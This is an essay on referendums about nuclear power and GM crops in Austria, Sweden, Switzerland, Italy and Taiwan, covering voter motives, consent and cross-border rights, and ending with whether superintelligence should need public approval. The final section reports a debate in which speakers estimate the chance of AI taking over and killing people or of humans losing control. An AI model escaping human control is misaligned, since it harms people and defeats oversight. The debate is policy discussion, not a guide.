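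| Supporters of | Gene Protection Initiative, 1998 | GM farming moratorium, 2005 | Closing reactors, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 46% | 73% | 79% |
| Christian Democrats | 33%* | 55%* | 39% |
| People's Party | 22%* | 46% | 20% |
| Radicals | 8% | 34% | 18% |
| No party | 36% | 53% | 42% |
| All voters interviewed | 34% | 56% | 46% |

(* Fewer than 50 people, so only a rough guide.)

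Social Democrats were much more likely to support restrictions than Radicals, the main pro-business party. The gap was 38 points in 1998, 39 in 2005 and 61 in 2016. But many people voted against their party's advice. The Social Democrats recommended a yes in 1998, and fewer than half of their supporters did so. In 2005 about half the supporters of the People's Party and the Christian Democrats went against their party's recommendation, as several of those parties' cantonal branches had done.

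Party also can't explain why the yes side lost in 1998 and won in 2005. Every group in the table moved towards yes between the two votes, by 17 to 27 points. The samples are small, but such a broad shift suggests that the result changed because the proposals were different, or because opinions of GM crops had changed.

*The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) presents the campaign as indirectly a confrontation between government and opposition, with the unions and employers' associations behind the government. This describes the leaders better than the voters, because the government's side could hardly have lost if everyone had followed the organisations they belonged to.

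Some Swedes did look to party or union leaders for guidance. Zetterberg called this type the "group-faithful" and described them as people who decided late and would rather have left the matter to politicians. Of the 58 he interviewed after the referendum, 72 per cent had voted, and about two-thirds of those voters had chosen Line 1 or 2.

### Values, trust and money

Zetterberg thought values might have divided Swedes more than age, sex, class or region. He used sixty questions to sort people into types. Some cared most about order, ambition and efficiency, which he called the values of production. Others cared most about personal growth and the quality of life. Among the "movers", ambitious people of the first kind, 73 per cent of those who voted chose Line 1 or 2. Among the "reformers", critical people of the second kind with a sense of mission, 66 per cent chose Line 3.

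Only 23 reformers told him how they had voted, and he warned that this was too few to rely on. The explanation is also partly circular, because he described reformers as people who often favour simple living and conservation, so their dislike of reactors isn't surprising. He made a more interesting historical argument that Swedish leaders chose reactors and their sites in the 1950s and 1960s, when most people wanted growth, and that critics became numerous only after values had changed. But he had no firm figures on values from before 1976.

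In the Swiss surveys, votes were also linked to broader beliefs. In 2005 the best predictor was people's views on the economy. Of those who wanted the state to intervene in the economy, 70 per cent supported the moratorium, compared with 43 per cent of those who wanted free competition. In 1998 about half of the voters who put the environment well ahead of prosperity supported the initiative, compared with 8 per cent of those with the opposite priority.

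Swiss voters followed their government's advice in eight of their nine votes on nuclear power, but the 2016 survey doesn't suggest that they did so out of trust. The government wanted a no, yet people who trusted it strongly were more likely to vote yes (50 per cent) than people who trusted it little (38 per cent). Only 6 per cent of no voters mentioned its recommendation as a reason. In 2005, trust in the government made no difference.

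Trust in the campaigners mattered much more. In 2016, 17 per cent of people with great trust in the electricity companies voted yes, compared with 57 per cent of those with little. The pattern was reversed for environmental groups, with 66 per cent of people who had great trust in them voting yes, compared with 29 per cent of those who had little. Views on nuclear power could also have shaped trust, since someone who fears reactors has a reason to distrust the companies that run them.

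Few people said they had voted for their own financial benefit. Only 15 per cent of no voters in 2016 mentioned costs or jobs, and yes voters hardly ever mentioned the jobs that renewable energy was supposed to create. When Zetterberg's institute asked Swedes what they wanted from an energy source, they ranked low cost last, behind environmental safety, freedom from risk and availability in a crisis.

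Economic interests were more visible in the 1998 vote on genetic engineering. Among no voters, 22 per cent mentioned the economy, mostly jobs. The initiative won 49 per cent of the vote in the poorest households and 22 per cent in the richest, but income mattered less than political views when Hardmeier and Scheiwiller analysed the two together. Richer voters may have had more to gain from the drug industry, or the scientists may just have impressed them more.

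People also react to plans for their own area. Caretti (1990) noted that every Swiss canton that had voted against nuclear power in 1984 voted to abandon it in 1990, as did Uri and Vaud. Uri and Vaud had both become sites for test drilling for nuclear waste. This may be a coincidence, but the drilling could plausibly have changed voters' minds.

### Would better-informed people have voted differently?

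Supporters of a technology often blame defeat on ignorance. *Cherno-shima, i.e., Italy and Nuclear Energy* (Grasso and Meloni, 2011) did so after Italy's second referendum. Grasso and Meloni, who worked for the Italian public research agency ENEA and favoured nuclear power, warned that letting public opinion decide energy policy left it subject to a lack of information and scientific culture. They wanted much more science education.

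More education doesn't reliably make people more favourable to a technology. In 1998, 27 per cent of the most educated Swiss voters supported restrictions on genetic engineering, compared with about 40 per cent of the rest. In 2005 education made no difference. In 2016 the pattern reversed, and 57 per cent of voters with a degree wanted to close the nuclear reactors early, compared with 40 per cent of those who had done an apprenticeship.

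Having a degree is not the same as knowing about reactors. Hensler and Hensler tested that knowledge directly in California and found that it had almost no connection with opinion. The Swiss surveys tested something easier, whether people knew what they were voting on. In 2016, 68 per cent of voters got full marks, which required only naming the subject and giving a reason related to it.

The 2005 survey showed a poorer understanding of the proposal. The moratorium covered only Swiss farming, but only about a third of voters knew this. Sixty-eight per cent described it as a general ban on genetic engineering, and about another tenth thought it would ban GM products, including imported food. Some of the 68 per cent may have known the details and just given the interviewer a short answer. But the reasons for voting no suggest real confusion, because 69 per cent of no voters worried about harm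 to research, which the moratorium did not restrict, and only 6 per cent said that GM crops were good for farming.

This also weakens the idea that the Swiss deliberately accepted genetic engineering in the laboratory but rejected it on the farm. Many did hold that view, but many yes voters in 2005 seem to have thought they were banning more than crops.

Supporters and opponents misunderstood the moratorium equally often, so there is no sign that a better-informed electorate would have rejected it. However, about 13 per cent of no voters meant to reject genetic engineering and should have voted yes, while hardly any yes voters made the opposite mistake. If everyone had voted as they meant to, the yes share would have been about 61 per cent instead of 56.

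That error did not change the result in 2005, but Hirter and Linder pointed out that voters had also made it in the Swiss nuclear vote of February 1979, when the initiative for a local veto on new plants won 48.8 per cent. If one in forty no voters meant to vote against nuclear power, and nobody made the opposite mistake, a majority of voters wanted the veto. The initiative would still have needed a majority of cantons to pass.

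### One opinion, different questions

In the 2016 survey, Lutz and Lebert asked people whether they wanted a Switzerland with or without nuclear power. Of those who had voted, 76 per cent wanted one without, as did 63 per cent of no voters and most supporters of every party. Yet only 46 per cent had voted to close the reactors.

The timetable accounts for most of the gap. Three of the five reactors would have had to close the following year, and 82 per cent of no voters agreed that this was unrealistic. When asked for their own reasons, 43 per cent said that the exit was rushed, and 42 per cent mentioned the electricity supply, such as shortages or imports. Six months later a clear majority accepted a law that banned new plants but set no closing dates for existing ones. Only 5 per cent of no voters had mentioned that law, although the government's supporters had treated the earlier no as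 an endorsement of it.

The people who draft a question can decide a vote without changing anyone's opinion. The Greens might have won with a later deadline. In Sweden, the party leaders wrote all three options and made sure that none would keep nuclear power permanently.

After the Gene Protection Initiative lost by two to one in 1998, one side concluded that the public was very strongly behind genetic engineering, while the other insisted that people still rejected it in food and farming. The survey partly supports both views. Among voters, 56 per cent leaned towards genetic engineering in general and 32 per cent against it. While 79 per cent approved of its use in medicine, 57 per cent opposed its use on animals.

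The initiative combined animals, crops and patents in a single question, so people with mixed views had to decide which part mattered most. Almost half of the voters who opposed genetic engineering on animals rejected the initiative anyway. They probably had medicine in mind, because patients and cures had dominated the campaign against the initiative. When asked what the initiative was about, 56 per cent of people described some kind of ban and only 7 per cent mentioned protection, although "protection" was in its name.

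Politicians learn more about what voters want when each proposal gets its own vote. In September 1990 the Swiss voted on three energy proposals on the same day. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (Buri and Schloeth, 1991) reports that 47 per cent voted for phasing out nuclear power, 55 per cent for a ten-year halt to new plants, and 71 per cent for a general article on energy policy. If the three had been combined into a single package, the result would not have shown which part voters wanted.

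### Do accidents decide?

Many people believe that voters turn against nuclear power after an accident and support it again once they have forgotten the accident. The table lists the three best-known accidents alongside votes held before and after them.

| Accident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Switzerland, Feb 1979: 48.8% want a local veto on new plants | Switzerland, May 1979: 68.9% accept parliament's milder rules. Sweden, Mar 1980: 58.1% accept twelve reactors |
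| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Switzerland, Sep 1984: 45.0% want no new plants | Italy, Nov 1987: 72–81% repeal laws that helped nuclear power. Switzerland, Sep 1990: 54.5% want no new plants for ten years |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Switzerland, May 2003: 33.7% want to close reactors | Italy, Jun 2011: 94% reject new plants. Switzerland, Nov 2016: 45.8% want to close reactors early |

Three Mile Island had little visible effect on the votes. It did cause the Swedish referendum by persuading the Social Democrats to agree to one. But the opponents' narrow lead in the polls of September 1979 had gone by December, and a year after the accident the Swedes voted to double their number of reactors. Austria had voted against starting Zwentendorf before any of the three accidents, and in the years after 1978 most polls moved towards starting it, despite Three Mile Island.

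The Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents mattered more. Swiss support for stopping new nuclear plants rose by nearly ten percentage points between the votes before and after Chernobyl, and support for closing old ones rose by twelve points between the votes before and after Fukushima. These figures are upper limits on the accidents' effects, because the first two votes were six years apart, the other two were thirteen years apart, and the proposals also differed.

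A shift of about ten points can reverse only a close result. The 2016 Swiss proposal for an early phase-out still lost by 1,300,860 votes to 1,099,409, more than five years after Fukushima (Bundesrat, 2017). Even among yes voters, only 12 per cent mentioned a nuclear accident or environmental disaster, while 24 per cent mentioned waste, which the campaigners had barely discussed. Other results fit the theory even less well. In January 2013, less than two years after Fukushima, most of the few Bulgarians who voted backed a new plant, and in 2018 the Taiwanese, who live much closer to Japan, voted to repeal their deadline for giving up nuclear power.

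Accidents also lead to votes that would not otherwise take place. According to Swissvotes, Chernobyl changed attitudes throughout Switzerland, and in the year of the accident opponents launched both of the initiatives that were voted on in 1990. The Greens launched their initiative within months of Fukushima. Because a Swiss initiative takes years to reach the ballot, people voted more than four years after Chernobyl and more than five years after Fukushima.

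Italians voted much sooner after nuclear accidents than the Swiss did, nineteen months after Chernobyl and three months after Fukushima. Grasso and Meloni say that just before Fukushima, Italian opinion was not against nuclear power, for the first time since Chernobyl. The petition for the second referendum was already a year old when the accident happened, so the accident didn't cause the vote. But it probably decided whether enough people turned out for the result to count, and the outcome might have been different if Italians had voted as long after the accident as the Swiss did.

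### What campaigns changed

Polls taken before a campaign were often badly wrong about the result. Polls in Austria put support for Zwentendorf at about 60 per cent, but the plant got 49.5 per cent of the vote. Gehmacher and Plasser (1980) wrote in *The Austrian nuclear power referendum and its influence* that the result surprised the country's politicians. The Gene Protection Initiative was far ahead a year before it lost by two to one. The 2016 phase-out also had broad support in early polls.

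The Swiss poll of October 2005 was much more accurate. Pauchard (2005), in *Swiss likely to approve both November votes*, reported 47 per cent for the moratorium on GM farming, 36 per cent against and 17 per cent undecided. Excluding the undecided, 57 per cent were in favour, and five weeks later 55.7 per cent voted for it. The undecided must have split about evenly, unless many others changed their minds. This agrees with Hirter and Linder, who found that support was nearly ten points lower among people who decided in the last six weeks than among those who decided earlier.

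People with doubts seem to prefer the situation they know. In the three campaigns where early support collapsed, a yes vote would have immediately started a reactor, stopped experiments or closed power stations. When Switzerland voted on a moratorium on GM crops in 2005, no Swiss farmer was growing them, so the moratorium's opponents had nothing concrete to warn about. Sweden also fits this pattern. Most of its twelve reactors were already running or ready to start, and the side that wanted to use them gained ground during the campaign.

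The 1998 campaign is the clearest evidence that voters can change their minds about a technology. In 1992, 57 per cent of people interviewed agreed that genetic engineering offered new ways to fight AIDS, cancer and other diseases. After the 1998 vote, 77 per cent did. Posters reached 41 per cent of citizens, almost twice the usual share, but most people denied that the media had influenced them. In 1997, 26 per cent said that media coverage had turned them against the technology and 12 per cent that it had made them more favourable. A year later the balance had reversed, to 10 and 16 per cent.

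Medical progress alone might have raised the first figure over six years, but it can't easily explain such a quick reversal in the second. The initiative's opponents also spent far more than its supporters.

Late in the 2016 campaign, opponents of the phase-out warned that Switzerland would end up using dirty coal power instead, but only 8 per cent of no voters mentioned this afterwards. Most voters had already decided by then, since 63 per cent said they had known from the start how they would vote.

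### How quorums change turnout

A turnout quorum can cause the low turnout it is meant to prevent, because it gives opponents of a change a reason to stay at home. The economists Helios Herrera and Andrea Mattozzi called this the "quorum paradox" in a 2010 paper. In their model, two groups work to get their supporters to vote. Both try hard when there is no quorum, and turnout may exceed half. If a quorum of half is imposed, the opponents may stop trying, and turnout then falls below half.

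Luís Aguiar-Conraria and Pedro Magalhães tested the idea the same year on referendums in European Union countries and found lower turnout where a turnout quorum applied. Countries with quorums may differ in other ways, but Italy's long run of void referendums is consistent with their finding.

Herrera and Mattozzi also found that an approval threshold has much the same effect as a turnout quorum. Voting no cannot help the yes side reach such a threshold, but if opponents expect the yes side to fall short, they have little reason to vote and their party has little reason to mobilize them. This probably kept many opponents of nuclear power at home during Taiwan's August 2025 referendum.

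## Do these votes amount to consent?

Whatever people's reasons for voting, a majority decision differs from consent in the everyday sense. A patient can refuse an operation even if every doctor thinks she should have it, but a voter who opposes a reactor still gets one if most other voters want it.

People also defend voting and informed consent for different reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a central defence of democracy rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and all of them judge independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 10,001 voters who each have a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority has a chance of about 98 per cent. A patient, however, can refuse treatment against the advice of many specialists, even if she is wrong about the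 medicine, because it is her body.

Condorcet's jury theorem supports referendums on technology less than it seems to. Voters who read the same newspapers don't judge independently. Even if they did, the majority would almost certainly be wrong if each voter had only a 49 per cent chance of being right. There may also be no right answer to how much risk cheap electricity is worth. A better argument for referendums is that a reactor has to run for everyone or for no one, and counting votes treats people equally. That gives the losing side a reason to accept the result, but it doesn't mean they agreed to the risk.

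### Why the medical model doesn't fit reactors

In 1983 the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed treating new technology as an experiment on society, which would need the informed consent of the people in it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), van de Poel accepts the comparison but thinks informed consent is the wrong requirement.

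One of van de Poel's reasons is that some risks are collective. Someone who worries about nanoparticles in sunscreen can buy another brand, but people living near a reactor can't individually opt out of the risk of a meltdown. If all of them had to agree to the reactor, any one of them could block it, however much the others would benefit. Van de Poel takes this objection from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It is also hard to identify everyone who might be affected, and the information they would need may not exist yet.

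Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent for everyone else, if its members had similar interests and ran similar risks. But they left it unclear whether the group had to be unanimous. If so, each member would still have a veto. Van de Poel doubts that a majority decision would still be informed consent.

Another objection is that consent comes too late. A patient accepts or refuses a treatment that someone else has proposed, but citizens ought to help decide what the options are. Swedish voters in 1980 had no say in choosing the three options on their ballot. The Swiss popular initiative does better because citizens write the proposal, though those who didn't write it can still only vote yes or no.

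Van de Poel keeps the principle behind consent, respect for people's autonomy, but protects it in other ways. To do this, four of his sixteen conditions require that people be informed, that "democratically legitimized bodies" approve the experiment, and that those exposed to it be able to influence it and withdraw from it. He recognises that a majority could demand unacceptable sacrifices from a few people, so other conditions require extra protection for the vulnerable, a fair distribution of dangers and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. On this view, a referendum can help make a risk acceptable, but even a huge majority wouldn't excuse a government from compensating the people near a nuclear plant after an accident.

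### Five votes against five conditions

Medical consent is still a useful standard for judging these votes. A doctor needs permission before giving a specific treatment, and it must come from the person who bears the risk, who must be informed and free to change her mind. Three of the five votes below were refusals, but the same questions apply, because a doctor also wants to know that a patient understands what she is refusing.

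| | Austria 1978 | Sweden 1980 | Italy 2011 | Switzerland 2005 | Taiwan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | No to one plant | Twelve reactors, then an end | No to new plants | No GM crops for five years | Yes to nuclear power |
| Before the fact | Yes | Half | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Informed | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | Unclear |
| Specific | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Open to withdrawal | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | After two years |
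| Given by those at risk | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

Austria voted before anyone was exposed to the Zwentendorf reactor, which had been paid for but had never run. Sweden already had six reactors running when it voted, so voters could give prior consent only to the six that were not yet running. Italy had no working reactors when it voted, and Switzerland had no commercial GM crops. Taiwan had shut its last reactor before its vote, but it must store the waste from more than forty years of nuclear power whatever its voters decide.

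It is hard to ask people early and also inform them well. Van de Poel describes this as the control dilemma, which David Collingridge formulated in 1980. When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it too heavily to change it. Austrians voted before all three of the best-known reactor accidents, and the Taiwanese after them. Van de Poel still considers nuclear power partly experimental, because we have so little experience disposing of its waste.

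Voters also get much of their information from campaigners who want to win, while patients get theirs from a doctor who has a duty to them. Austria and Sweden at least had long public debates. In Italy, leading supporters of nuclear power told people to stay at home instead of making the case for it. Most Swiss voters in 2005 described the moratorium as broader than it was. It is too early to know how well Taiwanese voters understood their question.

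To get around this problem, Philip Kitcher and James Fishkin have suggested that where the public can't use the scientific evidence, policy should be based on what informed voters would have chosen. The philosopher Arnon Keren replies that such a hypothetical decision might at most help show which policy is wise, but it has no authority. He is right, at least if the question is consent. If a conscious patient refuses an operation, surgeons can't go ahead just because they think she would agree if she read more.

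O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent provides only limited justification, because people agree to something under a particular description and not to everything it involves. A Swede who voted for twelve reactors had not agreed to bury their waste under a particular town. Austria's ballot named a single plant, and the Swiss moratorium named an activity and a period. Italy's question concerned two paragraphs about energy policy, so lawyers can still argue over whether voters rejected small modular reactors. Taiwan's question named no reactor and, as Joule Post notes, set no restart date, so Yes voters couldn't know whether they would end up living near a working reactor.

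People have to move house to opt out of a reactor's risks, but they can opt out of GM food much more easily, by reading the label and buying something else. The Swiss rules of 2005 followed this difference, whether or not anyone intended it. They still allowed imported GM food, which each person could refuse, but not GM crops, whose pollen can blow into a neighbour's field.

An electorate can reverse its vote only if someone calls another one. Swiss, Italian and Taiwanese citizens can force a new vote, though the Taiwanese must wait two years to raise the same question again. Austrians and Swedes could not force one, but their parliaments could hold one.

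None of the five votes meets every condition, so none is consent in the medical sense. They are collective decisions, and some were much better founded than others. Austria's vote comes closest to consent, but some people who would have lived within reach of the reactor were foreigners and had no vote.

### Who should have had a vote?

Zwentendorf is roughly 50 kilometres from the Czech border, about as far as the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín is from Austria. Czechoslovaks had no vote on Zwentendorf in 1978, and the people of Copenhagen had no vote in 1980 on the reactors across the water at Barsebäck. The Swiss initiative of February 1979 was meant to match votes to risk by giving nearby cantons a veto on new plants. But the proposed veto did not extend beyond the Swiss border, although the plant then under construction at Leibstadt faces Germany across the Rhine.

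*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) sets out the principle that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The political theorist Robert Goodin has made a far-reaching case for giving such people a vote. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he starts by asking why electorates have geographical boundaries. He answers that people who live near each other usually deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty, so it makes sense for them to decide things together.

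On this account, distance mattered only as a rough guide to whom a decision would affect, and it was a good guide when communities had little to do with each other. States and companies now affect people far away, so the reasons for giving neighbours a vote also apply to some foreigners. Goodin thinks their vote could be limited to the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide up powers.

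Nuclear power makes his case easier, because distance still matters and the border cuts through the area at risk. Linz, in Austria, is about 100 kilometres from the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín, while the Czech city of Ostrava is nearly 300 kilometres away. Yet only the people in Ostrava can vote for the parliament that sets Czech energy policy.

The all-affected principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. Nobody can list the voters until the options are known, and choosing the options is itself a decision. Goodin deals with this by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent version of the principle, but that it can no longer serve its original purpose of defining an electorate.

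It also isn't obvious that everyone affected should have an equal vote. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, thinks proportional influence fits best if democracy is a way of adding up interests. Weighting votes this way could have reversed the Austrian result, which depended on Vorarlberg, far from the plant. If each vote there had counted for less than about two-thirds of a vote elsewhere, the plant would have opened. But people in Vorarlberg cared a great deal about reactors, and someone would have had to decide whether that counted as being affected.

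Letting foreigners vote would raise another difficulty. Austrians near the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín share the danger but get few of the jobs and little of the tax revenue, so they have strong reason to vote no. If their votes decided the result, Czechs would bear most of the cost. A fair cross-border vote would probably require sharing the benefits too, and it would still exclude the people who will have to look after the waste centuries from now.

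### Austria's three court cases

Austria has no vote on its neighbours' reactors, so it has gone to court. In 2001 the province of Upper Austria and private landowners sued ČEZ, the mostly state-owned company that runs the Temelín plant. The province owned farmland with an agricultural college about 60 kilometres from the plant. Austrian law lets landowners stop a neighbour from sending unusual amounts of smoke, noise and the like onto their land, but they can only claim compensation if the neighbour's installation has an official permit. The parties disputed whether a Czech permit counted.

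In *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that Austria could not disregard the Czech permit for the Temelín nuclear plant while respecting Austrian permits, because that discriminated by nationality. The ruling left room for damages claims, so World Nuclear News' *Austrian courts cannot shut Temelin* (2009) goes too far in reporting that courts have no authority over another member state. Still, the judges treated a Czech nuclear permit like an Austrian factory permit, although no Austrian official could have licensed a nuclear plant. They thought that common European safety rules already protected the Austrians.

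In January 2002 about 915,000 Austrians signed a petition, backed by the Freedom Party, to block Czech membership of the European Union unless the Temelín nuclear plant closed. The Austrian government relied instead on a safety agreement with Prague, and the Czech Republic joined in 2004.

The second case concerned Hinkley Point C, a British nuclear plant about 1,000 kilometres from Austria. Austria tried to overturn the European Commission's approval of British state aid for the plant, which Lexxion's *The Common European Interest and the Environmental Impact of State Aid* describes as an exceedingly rare step against another member state. The European Court of Justice's *The Court of Justice confirms the Commission decision approving United Kingdom aid* (2020) explains that Austria lost because the aid didn't have to serve a common European interest and the treaties leave each country free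 to choose its own energy sources, including nuclear power.

Austria relies on the same freedom when it refuses nuclear power. A rule that let outsiders overturn Britain's choice might also have let them overturn Austria's. Part of the aid guaranteed investors compensation if politicians closed the plant early, which makes it more expensive for future British voters to withdraw permission from a station meant to run for 60 years.

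Austria finally won in September 2025, when the European Court of Justice annulled the Commission's approval of Hungarian state aid for two new reactors at Paks. Hungary had given the construction contract to a Russian company without inviting other bids, and Russia had agreed to lend €10 billion of the cost. According to the court's *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission’s decision to approve aid* (2025), the Commission should have checked whether awarding the contract this way broke the rules on public contracts before it approved the aid.

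Vienna.at reported that Leonore Gewessler, the leader of Austria's Greens, said the judges had "pulled the plug" on the Hungarian prime minister's nuclear dreams. Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, insisted in Paks II's *European Court of Justice ruling does not limit or slow down Paks* (2025) that the project would not slow down. Both had political reasons for their claims, but neither claim changes the fact that the same reactors might have been lawful if Hungary had invited bids. Austria won the case, but the judges did not decide that Austrians had any right to refuse the risk.

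People across a border have a weaker right than a vote. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a reactor must inform neighbours who might be harmed and let their public comment. It must consider what they say, but it doesn't need their agreement.

### Refusing at home and buying abroad

Countries that reject a technology can still benefit from risks that other people bear. Italy imports about 15 per cent of its electricity, much of it from France, where most electricity is nuclear. Austria has imported more electricity than it exported in most years since 2001, and some of those imports came from countries with reactors. This reverses Austria's complaint about Temelín, because the importing countries get the electricity while people elsewhere live near the reactors.

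Since 2015 Austrian suppliers have had to document the source of all the electricity they sell to consumers, and officially none of it is nuclear. But a supplier can buy certificates from a Norwegian hydroelectric plant separately from the electricity. The certificates therefore show which producers Austrians have paid to support, but little about the electricity that comes in from the Czech Republic.

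Austrians and Italians voted on reactors in their own countries, and a person can reasonably object to living near a plant without objecting to the electricity. Importing nuclear power therefore doesn't make the referendums dishonest, but it is harder to defend if the objection is that nobody should produce nuclear waste.

Switzerland has been more consistent on GM crops than its law requires. The Swiss feed industry has voluntarily imported practically no GM feed since 2008, though the Swiss import meat from countries that use it. The European Union imports about 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly from countries in the Americas where nearly all the soya is GM. Livestock farmers in member countries that ban growing GM crops can therefore feed their animals GM soya while people elsewhere bear any risks of growing it.

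### Does a no need as much justification as a yes?

A patient doesn't have to justify refusing treatment, mainly because she bears most of the consequences. When a majority refuses a technology, other people bear some of the consequences. Austria built a coal power station at Dürnrohr, near Zwentendorf, partly to replace the reactor, and burned coal there until 2019. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet in 2007 that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt hour, almost all from air pollution, and that nuclear power caused less than 0.1.

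Zwentendorf could have produced about 5 terawatt hours a year. If average European coal plants had supplied all that electricity instead, about 120 people a year would have died as a result. The real number was surely much lower, because Dürnrohr had modern filters and Austria also used hydropower and gas. But some people probably still died, and some of them may have lived abroad, since coal smoke crosses borders too. If Czechs deserved a say in whether Zwentendorf opened, they also deserved a say in whether coal replaced it.

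The toll of abandoning nuclear power is easier to see in Germany, which made the decision without a referendum. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more. Nobody can identify the people who died, and none of them consented to the increased use of coal.

There are still reasons to set a higher standard for approving a technology than for refusing it. A country can usually reverse a refusal, as Taiwan has now voted to do, but it can't get rid of nuclear waste by voting again or recall a gene that has spread to wild plants. Many people also think it is worse to impose a danger than to leave an existing one in place. Both arguments weaken when a refusal leads to new coal plants, because the plants impose a danger of their own and reversing the refusal later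 can't undo the deaths their smoke has caused.

A no vote therefore needs reasons too, and how strong they must be depends on what the country will use instead. The Swiss moratorium was easy to justify in 2005, when farmers had little use for GM crops, but it becomes harder to justify as better crops appear. If a blight-resistant potato would let farmers spray much less fungicide, a ban on growing it means accepting the extra spraying, and Swiss voters have never been asked about that.

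## Would superintelligence be the first technology to need public approval?

Nobody held a vote on the printing press, electricity or the internet. Opponents of the *Statement on Superintelligence* can therefore argue that it demands public approval, which no inventor has ever needed. Dean Ball gave a careful version of this argument in the debate that Shapira published. He said Americans traditionally build a technology first and gain experience with it, while courts deal with any harm and the lessons gradually become standards and laws.

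Max Tegmark denied that he was asking for anything unusual. Drug companies, aircraft makers and restaurants all need approval before they can sell to the public, and he complained that America regulates sandwiches more strictly than superintelligence. A company that wants to build a reactor, he added, must first show that it would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. (That figure is the American regulator's guideline, not a law.)

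Tegmark's examples all involve approval by experts or officials, which is only half of what the Statement requires. The votes on nuclear power and genetic engineering are better precedents for the other half, public buy-in.

### How Tegmark and Ball disagreed

Tegmark accepts that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars. Governments introduced seat belts and speed limits after people died on the roads. But he thinks this method fails when a single mistake could do too much harm, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb, even if they promise to be careful. He considers superintelligence more dangerous than a hydrogen bomb.

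He also cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had harmed over a hundred thousand American babies. It actually harmed more than ten thousand babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because an official at the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it. That refusal supports his case for approval in advance better than his own account does.

Ball agreed that lawsuits can't deal with the worst disasters, since no company could pay for a pandemic. But he put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance that humans would lose control at over 90 per cent if governments didn't regulate AI. Much of their disagreement about permission comes from this gap.

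Ball also worried about what people would be deciding. He would not support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though its results wouldn't worry him. But he thought a panel that included union representatives and could consider lost jobs might block a system that did far more good than harm. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said the Statement's signatories had different motives. Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces, feared for national security, while Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts.

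The Swiss record supports Ball on this point. The Gene Protection Initiative of 1998 combined several bans, and many people who disliked one part based their vote on another. The drafters of a referendum could avoid this problem by asking a narrow question, but only if they wanted to.

### Four versions of the claim

The claim that superintelligence would be the first technology to need public approval can mean at least four things.

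| Superintelligence would be the first technology to... | Closest precedent | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Face a popular vote | Nuclear power, 21 national votes since 1978 | No |
| Stay illegal until the public agrees | Nuclear plants in Montana, 1978–2021 | No |
| Need public approval before it exists | Human cloning in Switzerland, since 1992 | No, though the precedent is narrow |
| Need approval from more than one nation | GM crops in the European Union | Yes, if voters must approve it and not just governments |

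Montana's rule on nuclear plants is a clear precedent for a ban that voters could lift, and Austria's parties promised a similar rule in 1979. Neither electorate ever used this power.

Swiss voters, however, imposed such a ban and partly lifted it more than twenty years later. The constitutional article they accepted in 1992 let doctors develop only as many embryos as they could implant at once, which prevented them from testing several for hereditary disease and choosing a healthy one. In June 2015, 62 per cent voted to relax the rule, and a year later a similar majority approved the law that permitted testing.

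The same article shows that voters can decide about a technology before it exists. It banned human cloning four years before the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and changes to the human germ line 26 years before a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. Both bans are still in the constitution, so neither practice can become legal in Switzerland unless voters agree.

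Superintelligence differs from human cloning, which is a single, easily described act that no large industry wanted to carry out. It would be a general ability with countless uses, and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. In 1998, two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require proof in advance that a whole field of research was useful and safe. Requiring advance permission for a technology as broad and well funded as superintelligence would be new.

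There may also be little time left to ask the public before superintelligence is built. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company's Astra model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, one step short of superintelligence.

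No two countries have ever held a joint popular vote on a technology. Governments have made decisions about technology together, as when several EU members blocked new GM crops from the late 1990s until 2004. A signatory of the Statement argues in *the perpetual technological cage* that superintelligence needs a global consensus because everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. That is a good reason to consult other countries, but the Statement doesn't specify whose public must agree. If every country's public had to agree, any one country could stop the rest from going ahead.

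### Does software have a place?

A reactor stands near particular towns and pollen from a genetically engineered crop blows from a particular field, but a program can run anywhere, and anyone with a copy can make more. Ball argued that "bits" are very hard to regulate and that governments should look for physical chokepoints. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to build a dangerous virus.

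AI also has a chokepoint in data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their systems. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) calls them the physical backbone of AI. One under construction in Texas, mainly for the AI company Anthropic, is designed for 6,400 megawatts, about nine times what Zwentendorf would have produced.

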